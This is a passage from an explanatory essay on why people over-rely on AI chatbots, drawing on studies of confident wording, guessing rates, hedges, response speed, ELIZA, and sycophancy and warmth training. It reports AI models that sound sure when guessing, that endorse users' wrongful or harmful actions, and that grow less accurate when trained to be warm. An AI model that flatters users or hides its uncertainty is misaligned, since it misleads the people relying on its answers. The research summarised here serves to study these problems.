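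In general, let a be the share of answers that are right, r the chance that the speaker sounds sure when right, and w the chance that she sounds sure when wrong. Then

chance that a sure-sounding answer is right = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

The heuristic works only to the extent that r is larger than w. Now suppose a chatbot also gets 70 of 100 questions right but sounds sure nine times in ten whether it is right or wrong, so that it sounds sure on 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. A sure-sounding answer is right 63 times in 90, or 70 per cent of the time, the same as any other answer. A listener who goes by tone learns nothing about which answers are right, though she may feel as well informed as she did with the neighbour.

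People have a reason to avoid sounding sure when they are wrong, since a neighbour who is confidently wrong about the last bus will face complaints. A language model would have to learn the same caution from training, and some training has the opposite effect.

### Why models sound sure when they guess

Late in training, a second program called a reward model often scores a model's answers by imitating human raters. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) write in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that models are typically well calibrated before this stage and can become less so afterwards, because reward models tend to favour high confidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, point to the same cause, human raters' preference for answers that sound certain.

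Ordinary scoring has a similar effect. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, so a model trained on that score should guess every time. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above one half.

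Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence: reading the probabilities it computes for each possible answer, asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer recurs, reading the hedges in its wording, and asking it for a percentage. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities matched accuracy best and the stated percentages worst. The later training made the internal probabilities less well calibrated, but it improved the calibration of the confidence that models express in words or numbers. So this training can't be the only reason that models express doubt badly.

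In other results, stated percentages matched accuracy better than hedges did on some questions, though neither was a good guide for users. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used a program trained on human ratings to convert each hedge into a percentage. On a hard set of factual questions, the average gap between GPT-5 mini's expressed confidence and its accuracy was 48 percentage points for hedges and 29 for stated percentages. On two easier sets, hedges did somewhat better, with gaps of 25 and 29 points, compared with 32 and 33 for stated percentages.

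Choosing the right words seems to be difficult in itself. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small but including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models received simulated forecasts and picked labels for them from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually picked the same label for the same forecast, but the label often didn't fit the probability. They were even worse at labelling how uncertain a forecast was. Giving them the key figures directly, so that they had nothing to work out, did not solve the problem.

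### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in subjects that include health, law, business and science, from a firm that compares AI models. The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is in effect a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Right answers don't enter the formula. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its guessing rate is 20 / 40, or 50 per cent. The share of its answers that were wrong is lower, at 20 / 80, or 25 per cent.

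In late October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the rate at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, though much less than GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, which had a rate of 92 per cent on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

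A reader cares more about how often the answers she gets are wrong, which for some models can be calculated from the firm's other figures. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has 79 per cent right and a net score of 67, so about 12 per cent of its answers must be wrong, which makes its guessing rate roughly 57 per cent. The other rows use the same arithmetic.

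| Model | Guessing rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 13% |

Fable guesses at least as readily as Opus when it can't answer correctly, but that happens less often. Argon can answer the fewest questions of the four models, and it declines most of those it can't answer. Readers therefore have good grounds to believe the answers it does give, so the confidence heuristic can work with a language model if developers build it to decline questions it can't answer correctly. A low guessing rate alone proves little, though. The very small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest, at 8 per cent, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

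These rates are far higher than the error rate in everyday use. The questions are hard, and the current version leaves out those that had become too easy. The measure also records only whether a model answered, not how sure it sounded.

### What readers infer from an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

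Researchers compared readers' estimates of whether the models' answers were right with the models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 representing chance and 1 perfect judgement. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how many answers were right.

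These models are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes. But the readers struggled because they were judging explanations on subjects they didn't know, and people who ask a chatbot a question are usually in the same position.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference.

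Fluency doesn't obviously explain this, since 115 words take more effort to read than nine. Readers may take length, like confidence, as a sign that the writer knows the subject. But a chatbot can add another hundred words with almost no extra time or computation.

### What hedges do

Hedges did affect readers' confidence in the same experiments. Confidence was lowest in answers that began with "I am not sure", higher in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and highest in those that began with "I am sure". This held for all three models.

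Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, with "I am not sure" paired with low confidence and "I am sure" with high. In these ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the study used a chatbot that hedged this way, but the result suggests that readers could make use of one.

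However, participants' own answers did not improve. They also had to answer the multiple-choice questions, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. A well-placed hedge can show readers that an answer is doubtful, but they need another source to find a better one.

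In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues studied wrong answers in an experiment where 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the gain to people following fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

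Hedges presumably lower agreement with right answers too. Steyvers and colleagues assigned them without regard to whether the answer was right, and confidence fell on average. The harm done by hedging a correct answer depends on whether the reader checks the answer or dismisses it. Suppose the chatbot had told the woman with the cold, "I'm not certain, but the sachets may contain paracetamol as well." The warning would be correct, but the hedge might lead her to dismiss it. If she instead took the hedge as a reason to read the box, she would lose a minute.

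### Confidence in other languages

To isolate the effect of wording, Rathi and colleagues showed people hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening of an AI system's reply ("I think it's...") and no answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The study recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, and each person did the task in both English and the other language.

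Separately, the researchers had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice exam questions with an expression of confidence, and measured how often its strongly worded answers were wrong. Multiplying that error rate by the reliance rate gives a rough estimate of how likely a person is to rely on a strongly worded wrong answer.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
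|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The risk column assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That is fair when they can't see the answer but may not hold when they can. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely on plain answers ("The answer is...") even more than on strongly worded ones. Models rarely express confidence unless prompted to, so a chatbot's default wording is the kind people rely on most.

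Japanese speakers and writers hedge more than English ones, and GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, with weak wording in 59 per cent of its replies. The extra hedging did not reduce the risk, because the bilingual participants relied more on every type of confidence expression, including hedges, in Japanese than in English.

Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to read answers with varied wording and mark the lowest and highest confidence the AI model seemed to have. Even within one language the typical range was wide, about 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones.

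Japanese readers heard less confidence in strong wording in one study, yet relied on it more in another. These findings need not contradict each other, because how sure an answer sounds is separate from whether a person acts on it, as trust is from reliance in general. The two studies also had different participants, and the numbers in Terranova and colleagues' study are small.

People who read English as a second language may misjudge an English hedge by reading it as they would one in their own language. Slower reading should make the text feel less fluent, and so a little less true, but it also makes checking other English sources slower. They could ask in their own language instead, but Terranova and colleagues found that models were better calibrated in English than in the other six languages tested. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong more often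 in every other language they tested than in English, including 18 per cent of the time in Mandarin. All the bilingual participants in the Rathi study had advanced skills in both languages, so people with weaker English may fare worse.

### Would people learn to ignore hedges?

One objection to hedging is that users will learn to ignore "I'm not sure" if a chatbot says it about everything. The Japanese results are consistent with this, although they reflect habits from a lifetime of conversation, not from using a chatbot. In the formula for the confidence heuristic, a model that hedges everything is no better than one that hedges nothing, since r and w are again equal.

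Hedging every answer would be a poor policy even if people never got used to it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 80 per cent of plain answers and 50 per cent of hedged ones. The table compares three policies. In the third, the chatbot hedges only 25 answers, 15 of them wrong and 10 right.

| | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Right answers accepted, of 80 |
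|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 16 | 64 |
| A hedge on every answer | 10 | 40 |
| A hedge on 25 doubtful answers | 11.5 | 61 |

Hedging everything avoids six errors but loses 24 right answers, while selective hedging avoids 4.5 errors and loses only three. If users learn to ignore a hedge that appears everywhere, their results return to those in the first row, and the hedges only make the chatbot more tiresome to read. A hedge on a quarter of the answers keeps its meaning because most answers don't have one. It would also help users know which questions are hard, so they could save their checking for those.

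Hedging only works if models hedge the answers that are likely to be wrong, and at present they do this imperfectly. Tao and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure narrowed the gap between its expressed confidence and its accuracy on the hardest questions from 48 points to 34. Its hedges also distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably, with the discrimination score rising from 0.76 to 0.81. Further training on a set of hedged answers improved a smaller model on both measures.

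## Instant answers

A chatbot usually starts to answer within seconds, at any hour. This could lead to over-reliance because people may believe a fast answer more than a slow one. Even if they don't, they may ask far more often because asking is so easy.

More asking would matter even if the chatbot were better than the person it replaced. Suppose a man asks a well-informed friend five questions a week, and she is wrong one time in ten. If he accepts 80 per cent of her wrong answers, he takes in 0.4 errors a week. He then starts using a chatbot that is wrong only one time in 20, and he asks it 40 questions a week. If he still accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers, he takes in 1.6 errors a week, four times as many as before. (He also gets 38 right answers instead of 4.5, so he may well be better off.)

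### Fast and slow predictions

The clearest evidence that people trust fast machines more predates today's chatbots. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) reported seven studies with 1,928 participants in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. In most of them, people imagined a job that involved forecasting, such as predicting a product's sales, and received a prediction from either a colleague or an algorithm. They also read how quickly the prediction had come, for example "immediately" or "after a long pause".

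In the third study, 486 people rated the accuracy of predictions from 1 to 7. They rated a colleague's predictions about a point and a half higher when the colleague was slow (4.85) than when the colleague was fast (3.34). They rated an algorithm's predictions slightly higher when it was fast (4.91) than when it was slow (4.69).

People took slowness as a sign of effort from both the colleague and the algorithm, but effort counted only in the colleague's favour. About four in five participants thought that predicting sales was hard for a person, and about as many thought it was easy for an algorithm. People tend to see time spent on a hard task as a sign of care. Efendić and colleagues describe an experiment by Kruger and colleagues in which people preferred whichever of two paintings had supposedly taken the artist 18 hours instead of four. When Efendić and colleagues told participants that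 a forecast was hard because little information was available, participants rated slow predictions higher than fast ones, averaged over colleagues and algorithms.

Timing also affected choices with money at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each labelled with a time of either roughly one to three seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three predictions and earned five pence for each correct one. Fast predictions made up 63.5 per cent of their picks, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. The preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league, than among Britons (67.6 against 59.3 per cent). People may rely more on timing when they know little about the subject.

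But being fast may not have earned an algorithm any extra trust. In another study, people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague instead. The average was 3.90 out of 7 after a slow prediction and 3.48 after a fast one. A separate group of 50 people, who learned nothing about timing, averaged 3.54, almost the same as for the fast prediction. People seem to have expected the algorithm to be fast and trusted it somewhat less when it was slow.

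### Waiting for a chatbot

A forecast is a single number, but people often ask chatbots for advice or writing, which may seem harder for a machine. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans do three such tasks with GPT-4o. One was to improve a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer, and the rest appeared at the same pace for everyone.

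People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did, but did not differ reliably from the 20-second group. Trust in the information did not differ reliably between the groups, whose averages all fell between 5.80 and 6.19. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31 per cent took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) similarly read a chatbot's visible thinking time as effort, and some said they trusted the chatbot more.

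The result is different for speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk aloud to characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist. People rated a character less competent and were less willing to talk to it again when it stayed silent for 6.5 seconds before replying than when it replied after 1.5 seconds. Several seconds of silence are awkward in a spoken conversation but ordinary in a text chat, so speed may matter more for a voice assistant than for a chatbot on a screen.

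### The lottery in a chatbot arena

These studies collected ratings in experiments. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) instead used votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for the better one. The site's designers had expected people might see faster answers as more reliable.

Ordinary votes can't test this, because fast answers tend to be shorter and slow models are often stronger. But from March 2026 the site stored answers for reuse to save money. When a visitor opened with a question that the same model had recently answered for someone else, the software randomly chose whether to replay the stored answer or have the model write a new one, which appeared bit by bit. A typical replay filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a typical new answer took 4.3 seconds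 to finish.

The draw assigns visitors to a version at random, as in a medical trial, with the same model and question in both versions. Chen and colleagues checked that the two groups of visitors were alike and that the answers were nearly equal in length. A replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, excluding votes for a tie.

The stored answers might have been slightly worse than the new ones, but Chen and colleagues could also compare the same text in both forms, because every replay repeated an answer that an earlier visitor had watched the model write. The 265 texts with decisive votes in both forms won 57 per cent of those votes when they unfolded on the screen and 29 per cent when they appeared at once. Not all of these appearances were randomly assigned, but the comparison rules out differences in wording as the explanation. When a text appeared at once,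 voters were also more likely to call it superficial (by 12 points) and incorrect (by 7).

This is strong evidence that an instant block of text doesn't gain credibility from its speed, at least when compared with an answer that is still being written. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a vote records a preference and the labels were optional. The questions were also mostly short ones that many visitors asked, such as what the capital of France is. Readers may think instant text took less effort, or they may find it harder to follow than text that appears at a readable pace, and the votes can't distinguish these explanations.

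Among answers that appeared gradually, Chen and colleagues found no clear evidence that a few seconds more or less affected the vote. They compared answers that arrived quickly with those that a busy provider had slowed down, and estimated that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points, a range that includes no effect. Most users see answers appear gradually, because chatbots normally show their text as they write it.

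### Do people ask more when answers are fast?

Researchers can also use the delays caused by busy providers to test the second claim. On a day when many people use a model, all its answers slow down, whatever the question. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1 per cent of them. When the first answers took twice as long as usual, that share was about 1.3 percentage points lower. An estimate based only on congestion delays was similar but less precise.

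Most of the loss came from long waits. In the fastest 80 per cent of conversations, with typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds, speed made almost no difference. In the slowest tenth, where people typically waited nearly two minutes, they were 3.6 points less likely to ask again than in the fastest tenth.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. People were less likely to send another message after congestion slowed a reply. This effect came mainly from older models and from later in the conversation. For newer GPT-4-class models, the estimated effect of congestion was not distinguishable from zero.

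Other results show no effect. The instant replays on compar:IA did not detectably change how many visitors asked a second question, and participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment sent about as many prompts after 20-second waits as after 2-second ones. Both groups had little reason to ask more or fewer questions, since the replayed questions were short and often set as exercises, and Tan and colleagues required everyone to finish the same tasks. A missing follow-up question is also hard to interpret, because some people stop when they are tired of waiting and others when they have what they need.

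Long waits therefore discourage some questions, but there is little sign that cutting a few seconds from a short wait leads people to ask more. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot may otherwise have to wait for a doctor's appointment next week or for a sister to ring back tonight. If an extra minute puts some people off, an extra day should put off many more. That is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a chatbot with a source that takes hours or days to reply.

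### Personal questions to a source that is always available

Cheng, Lam and colleagues argue in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) that constant access and immediate answers make it easy to hand over personal judgements to a chatbot. They call it "oracle" use when someone asks the chatbot to supply the interpretation, the decision or the words. Asking "Was I wrong to miss my cousin's wedding?" would count, but asking for different ways the cousin might see it would not.

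To measure such use, they collected the chat histories of 52 people and used a language model to label the 140,834 messages, which were sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The number of messages per person doubled each year. The odds that a personal question was oracle-style rose by 40 per cent a year. At that rate, someone who asked half of their personal questions this way one year would ask about 58 per cent of them this way the next.

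The participants were regular users who already took personal matters to chatbots. The trend is also not universal. Oracle-style requests did not grow as a share of all the messages these people sent, partly because they asked for less ghost-writing. The overall share did not change significantly in WildChat either, which covers an earlier period.

Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Asking the chatbot to decide something was the most common kind in the records, but came third in participants' own rankings. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 said the amount was about right. One person resolved to think about prompts beforehand, saying, "Right now I just type what comes to my head".

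These records show that use grew, but they don't show why. Chatbots already answered within seconds at the start of the period, so their speed alone can't explain the rise since then. Over the same period, the models improved and people had time to form habits. Constant availability may have helped those habits form, as Cheng and colleagues argue, but they didn't measure the connection.

Their experiment can't isolate speed either. They had 520 people discuss a decision with a partner labelled as an AI or as another participant, but the partner was always a language model. Oracle-style requests made up 20.0 per cent of messages to the "AI" and 11.1 per cent of messages to the "human". To make the "human" believable, the researchers delayed its replies and told the model to play a person, so the label, the timing and the style of conversation all differed.

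### The missing pause

The evidence suggests that speed adds to over-reliance more by making it easy to ask, and by removing a pause in which the person might think or ask someone else, than by making answers seem credible. Researchers measured the weak effect on credibility and the drawbacks of long waits, but the role of the pause is mostly inferred.

Park (2020) provides some direct support. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, people received advice from faster or slower algorithms on simple visual recognition tasks. With a slower algorithm, they followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less, so they were better calibrated, not just more cautious. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own method with the algorithm's. However, these tasks were very different from asking whether to leave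 a job.

In Tan and colleagues' study, only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay described doing something useful with it, such as planning the next question, so designers who add delays on purpose can't count on users to reflect. Hurrying people does not necessarily make them more gullible, judging by Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second limit.

There is even less evidence on whether a wait leads people to ask someone else. Participants in Efendić and colleagues' study said they would be more likely to consult a colleague after a slow prediction, but apparently because they trusted the slow algorithm less, not because they had more time. They were also imagining an office where a colleague was available. A person who lives alone may have nobody to ask while waiting, in which case an instant answer takes away only the chance to think.

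The effect of a chatbot's constant availability depends on what the person would have done without it. If the chatbot had been offline at midnight, the woman with the cold might have read the box, or waited until morning and rung a pharmacist. She might also have drunk the sachet without asking anyone and taken the same double dose.

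## Warmth, agreement and the appearance of a mind

A chatbot replies to what a person has just said, which until recently only other people did. The box of cold remedy and a pharmacist's website could both have corrected the woman's mistake, but neither could reply to her. Users bring habits from human conversation to chatbots, including the habit of believing a friendly, attentive partner without asking for proof.

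### What ELIZA's users supplied themselves

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations by matching patterns, without using the meaning of what the person typed. It searched a sentence for keywords, split the sentence around them, and put the pieces into a ready-made template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could keep the word between "you" and "me", add a stock opening and print "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark or reused something the person had typed earlier.

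Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. People likewise credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight, which Weizenbaum called "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Some users were very hard to convince that they had not been talking to a human.

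Today's chatbots are much more capable than ELIZA and can usually explain, for example, how a boat works. But a reader who charitably fills in the gaps in an answer may not notice that it misses the point of her question.

### Politeness towards computers

Nass and colleagues (1996) proposed that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. To test this for politeness, Nass, Moon and Carney had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then rate its performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave the highest ratings, just as people tend to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks. A second study, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result. Each study had only about ten people per group, so neither is strong evidence alone.

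*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews similar experiments, in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours to them. People also thought a television set showed better programmes when it was presented as a specialist set. Nass and Moon argue that people follow these social rules with machines out of habit, without thinking, and that anthropomorphism cannot explain the results. If so, a person can sincerely say that a chatbot has no mind and still treat it as if it had one.

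These experiments measured politeness and ratings, not whether people believed false statements. Their participants also had far less experience with computers than people do now. Politeness could lead to over-reliance if users feel that checking an answer is rude, but this is a guess.

### Three features of a friendly reply

A reply that seems friendly may have a human-like style, warmth or agreement, or all three. Suppose the woman with the cold had asked, "I can have a sachet with my paracetamol, can't I?" A chatbot with a human-like style might write, "I always reach for those when I'm under the weather," as if it could catch a cold. A warm one might write, "You poor thing, that sounds miserable." One that agreed might write, "Yes, you're quite right."

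Only the agreement would put her at risk directly. A chatbot could be warm and still contradict her: "You poor thing. Please don't take the sachet, because it contains paracetamol too." Human-like style and warmth could do harm indirectly, by making her more willing to believe a wrong answer or by making the model more likely to give one.

### How often chatbots agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because their charts label each model with its difference from the human rate.

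On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models endorsed 47 per cent of harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

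The figures for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Most replies were of this kind. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The models, which include GPT-4o, are no longer the latest, so current rates may differ.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing reply, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

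| | Imagined conflict, reply style varied | Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on how people saw the conflict were smaller when the conflict was their own, perhaps because they knew more about it and had already made up their minds. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had received criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreement. This may be partly because the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

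The experiments had no neutral reply, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Extra certainty was clearly a mistake in the imagined conflicts, at least by the forum's standards, but some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, in which case being surer was not a mistake.

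Participants rated the agreeing chatbots as better and more trustworthy, and often described them as "objective" or "fair". A developer that trains a model on users' ratings may therefore be teaching it to agree. Agreement is more dangerous if a user is seeking confirmation of a delusion.

### Human-like style and the "AI" label

The two experiments with imagined conflicts also tested whether it matters how human the adviser seems. In one, half the replies were informal, warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. In the other, participants read identical replies but were told they came from either an AI system or another person.

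Neither the style nor the label made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement had about the same influence in either style and under either label. Each combination had only about 200 people, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The first experiment varied warmth and human-like style together, so it can't separate their effects.

People rated the adviser higher when it was labelled human, by 0.56 points on ability and 1.09 points on integrity. They trusted the AI system less, but its agreement swayed them about as much as the supposed human's did. This is another case in which trust is a poor predictor of reliance, and it suggests that reminding users they are talking to a machine will not protect them from flattery.

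### When agreement is good evidence

People can reasonably feel surer when an adviser agrees with them, because two independent judgements are better than one. But agreement is good evidence only if the adviser would probably have disagreed if the person had been wrong. The same reasoning applies to the confidence heuristic, with a confident tone in place of agreement.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he was right to refuse to lend his brother money. He asks a candid friend, who would agree nine times in ten if he was right and one time in ten if he was wrong. If she agrees, his chance of being right rises to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or 93 per cent.

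A chatbot might also agree nine times in ten when he is right but five times in ten when he is wrong, roughly the rate at which the models sided with the Reddit posters. Its agreement then raises the chance that he is right from 60 per cent to only (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 73 per cent. If it agrees with everyone, the chance stays at 60 per cent. If he gives the chatbot's agreement as much weight as the friend's, he will be much too sure of himself, even though it was reasonable to ask for a second opinion.

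### Agreement and reduced scrutiny

Users may also check an answer less carefully when they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's verdict and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

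People who agreed more also trusted more (correlation 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (correlation −0.29). Agreement may have made them less watchful, as Park and colleagues suggest. But noticing an error also gives people a reason to reject the verdict, which would produce the same correlation.

People reported an error in 69 per cent of the answers with a contradiction, 66 per cent of those with an invented detail and only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. Some of these reports were probably guesses, since they also reported an error in 16 per cent of the answers that had no error. The low figure for missing steps is a concern for everyday use because an answer can mislead by leaving something out.

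Confident wording also lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording, but it did not measurably change their agreement or trust.

### When people prefer disagreement

Flattery doesn't always win people over. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One recommended the option the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. A third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite, such as by telling a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help the children.

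Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40 per cent), followed by the one that matched both (31 per cent) and the one that matched only the decision (29 per cent). They could read all three replies side by side and nobody was accusing them of anything, so disagreement may have felt like a fresh idea. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, disagreement meant being told they had behaved badly.

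People no longer preferred a dissenting adviser when they chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advisers' recommendations. They also rejected all three more often as the adviser's role grew, from 12 per cent of the time when they could consult it to 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them and 38 per cent when it would act for them. All the tasks were hypothetical, so the study shows which advisers people would use, not whether they would accept an adviser's mistakes.

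### Models trained to be warm

Warmth may affect the quality of a model's answers. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone without changing the content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested each model before and after training with questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

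Wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, but no test had an average rise above 8.6 on plain questions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), someone asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

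Adding a sentence about the user's feelings or beliefs often widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, the widest for any single emotion, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Warmth training seems to have made models more sycophantic as well as less accurate. A warm chatbot may be least reliable with people who are both unhappy and mistaken, and they may also be especially glad of its warmth.

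Standard tests might not reveal the problem. Apart from one small model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

### Is warmth to blame, or the training data?

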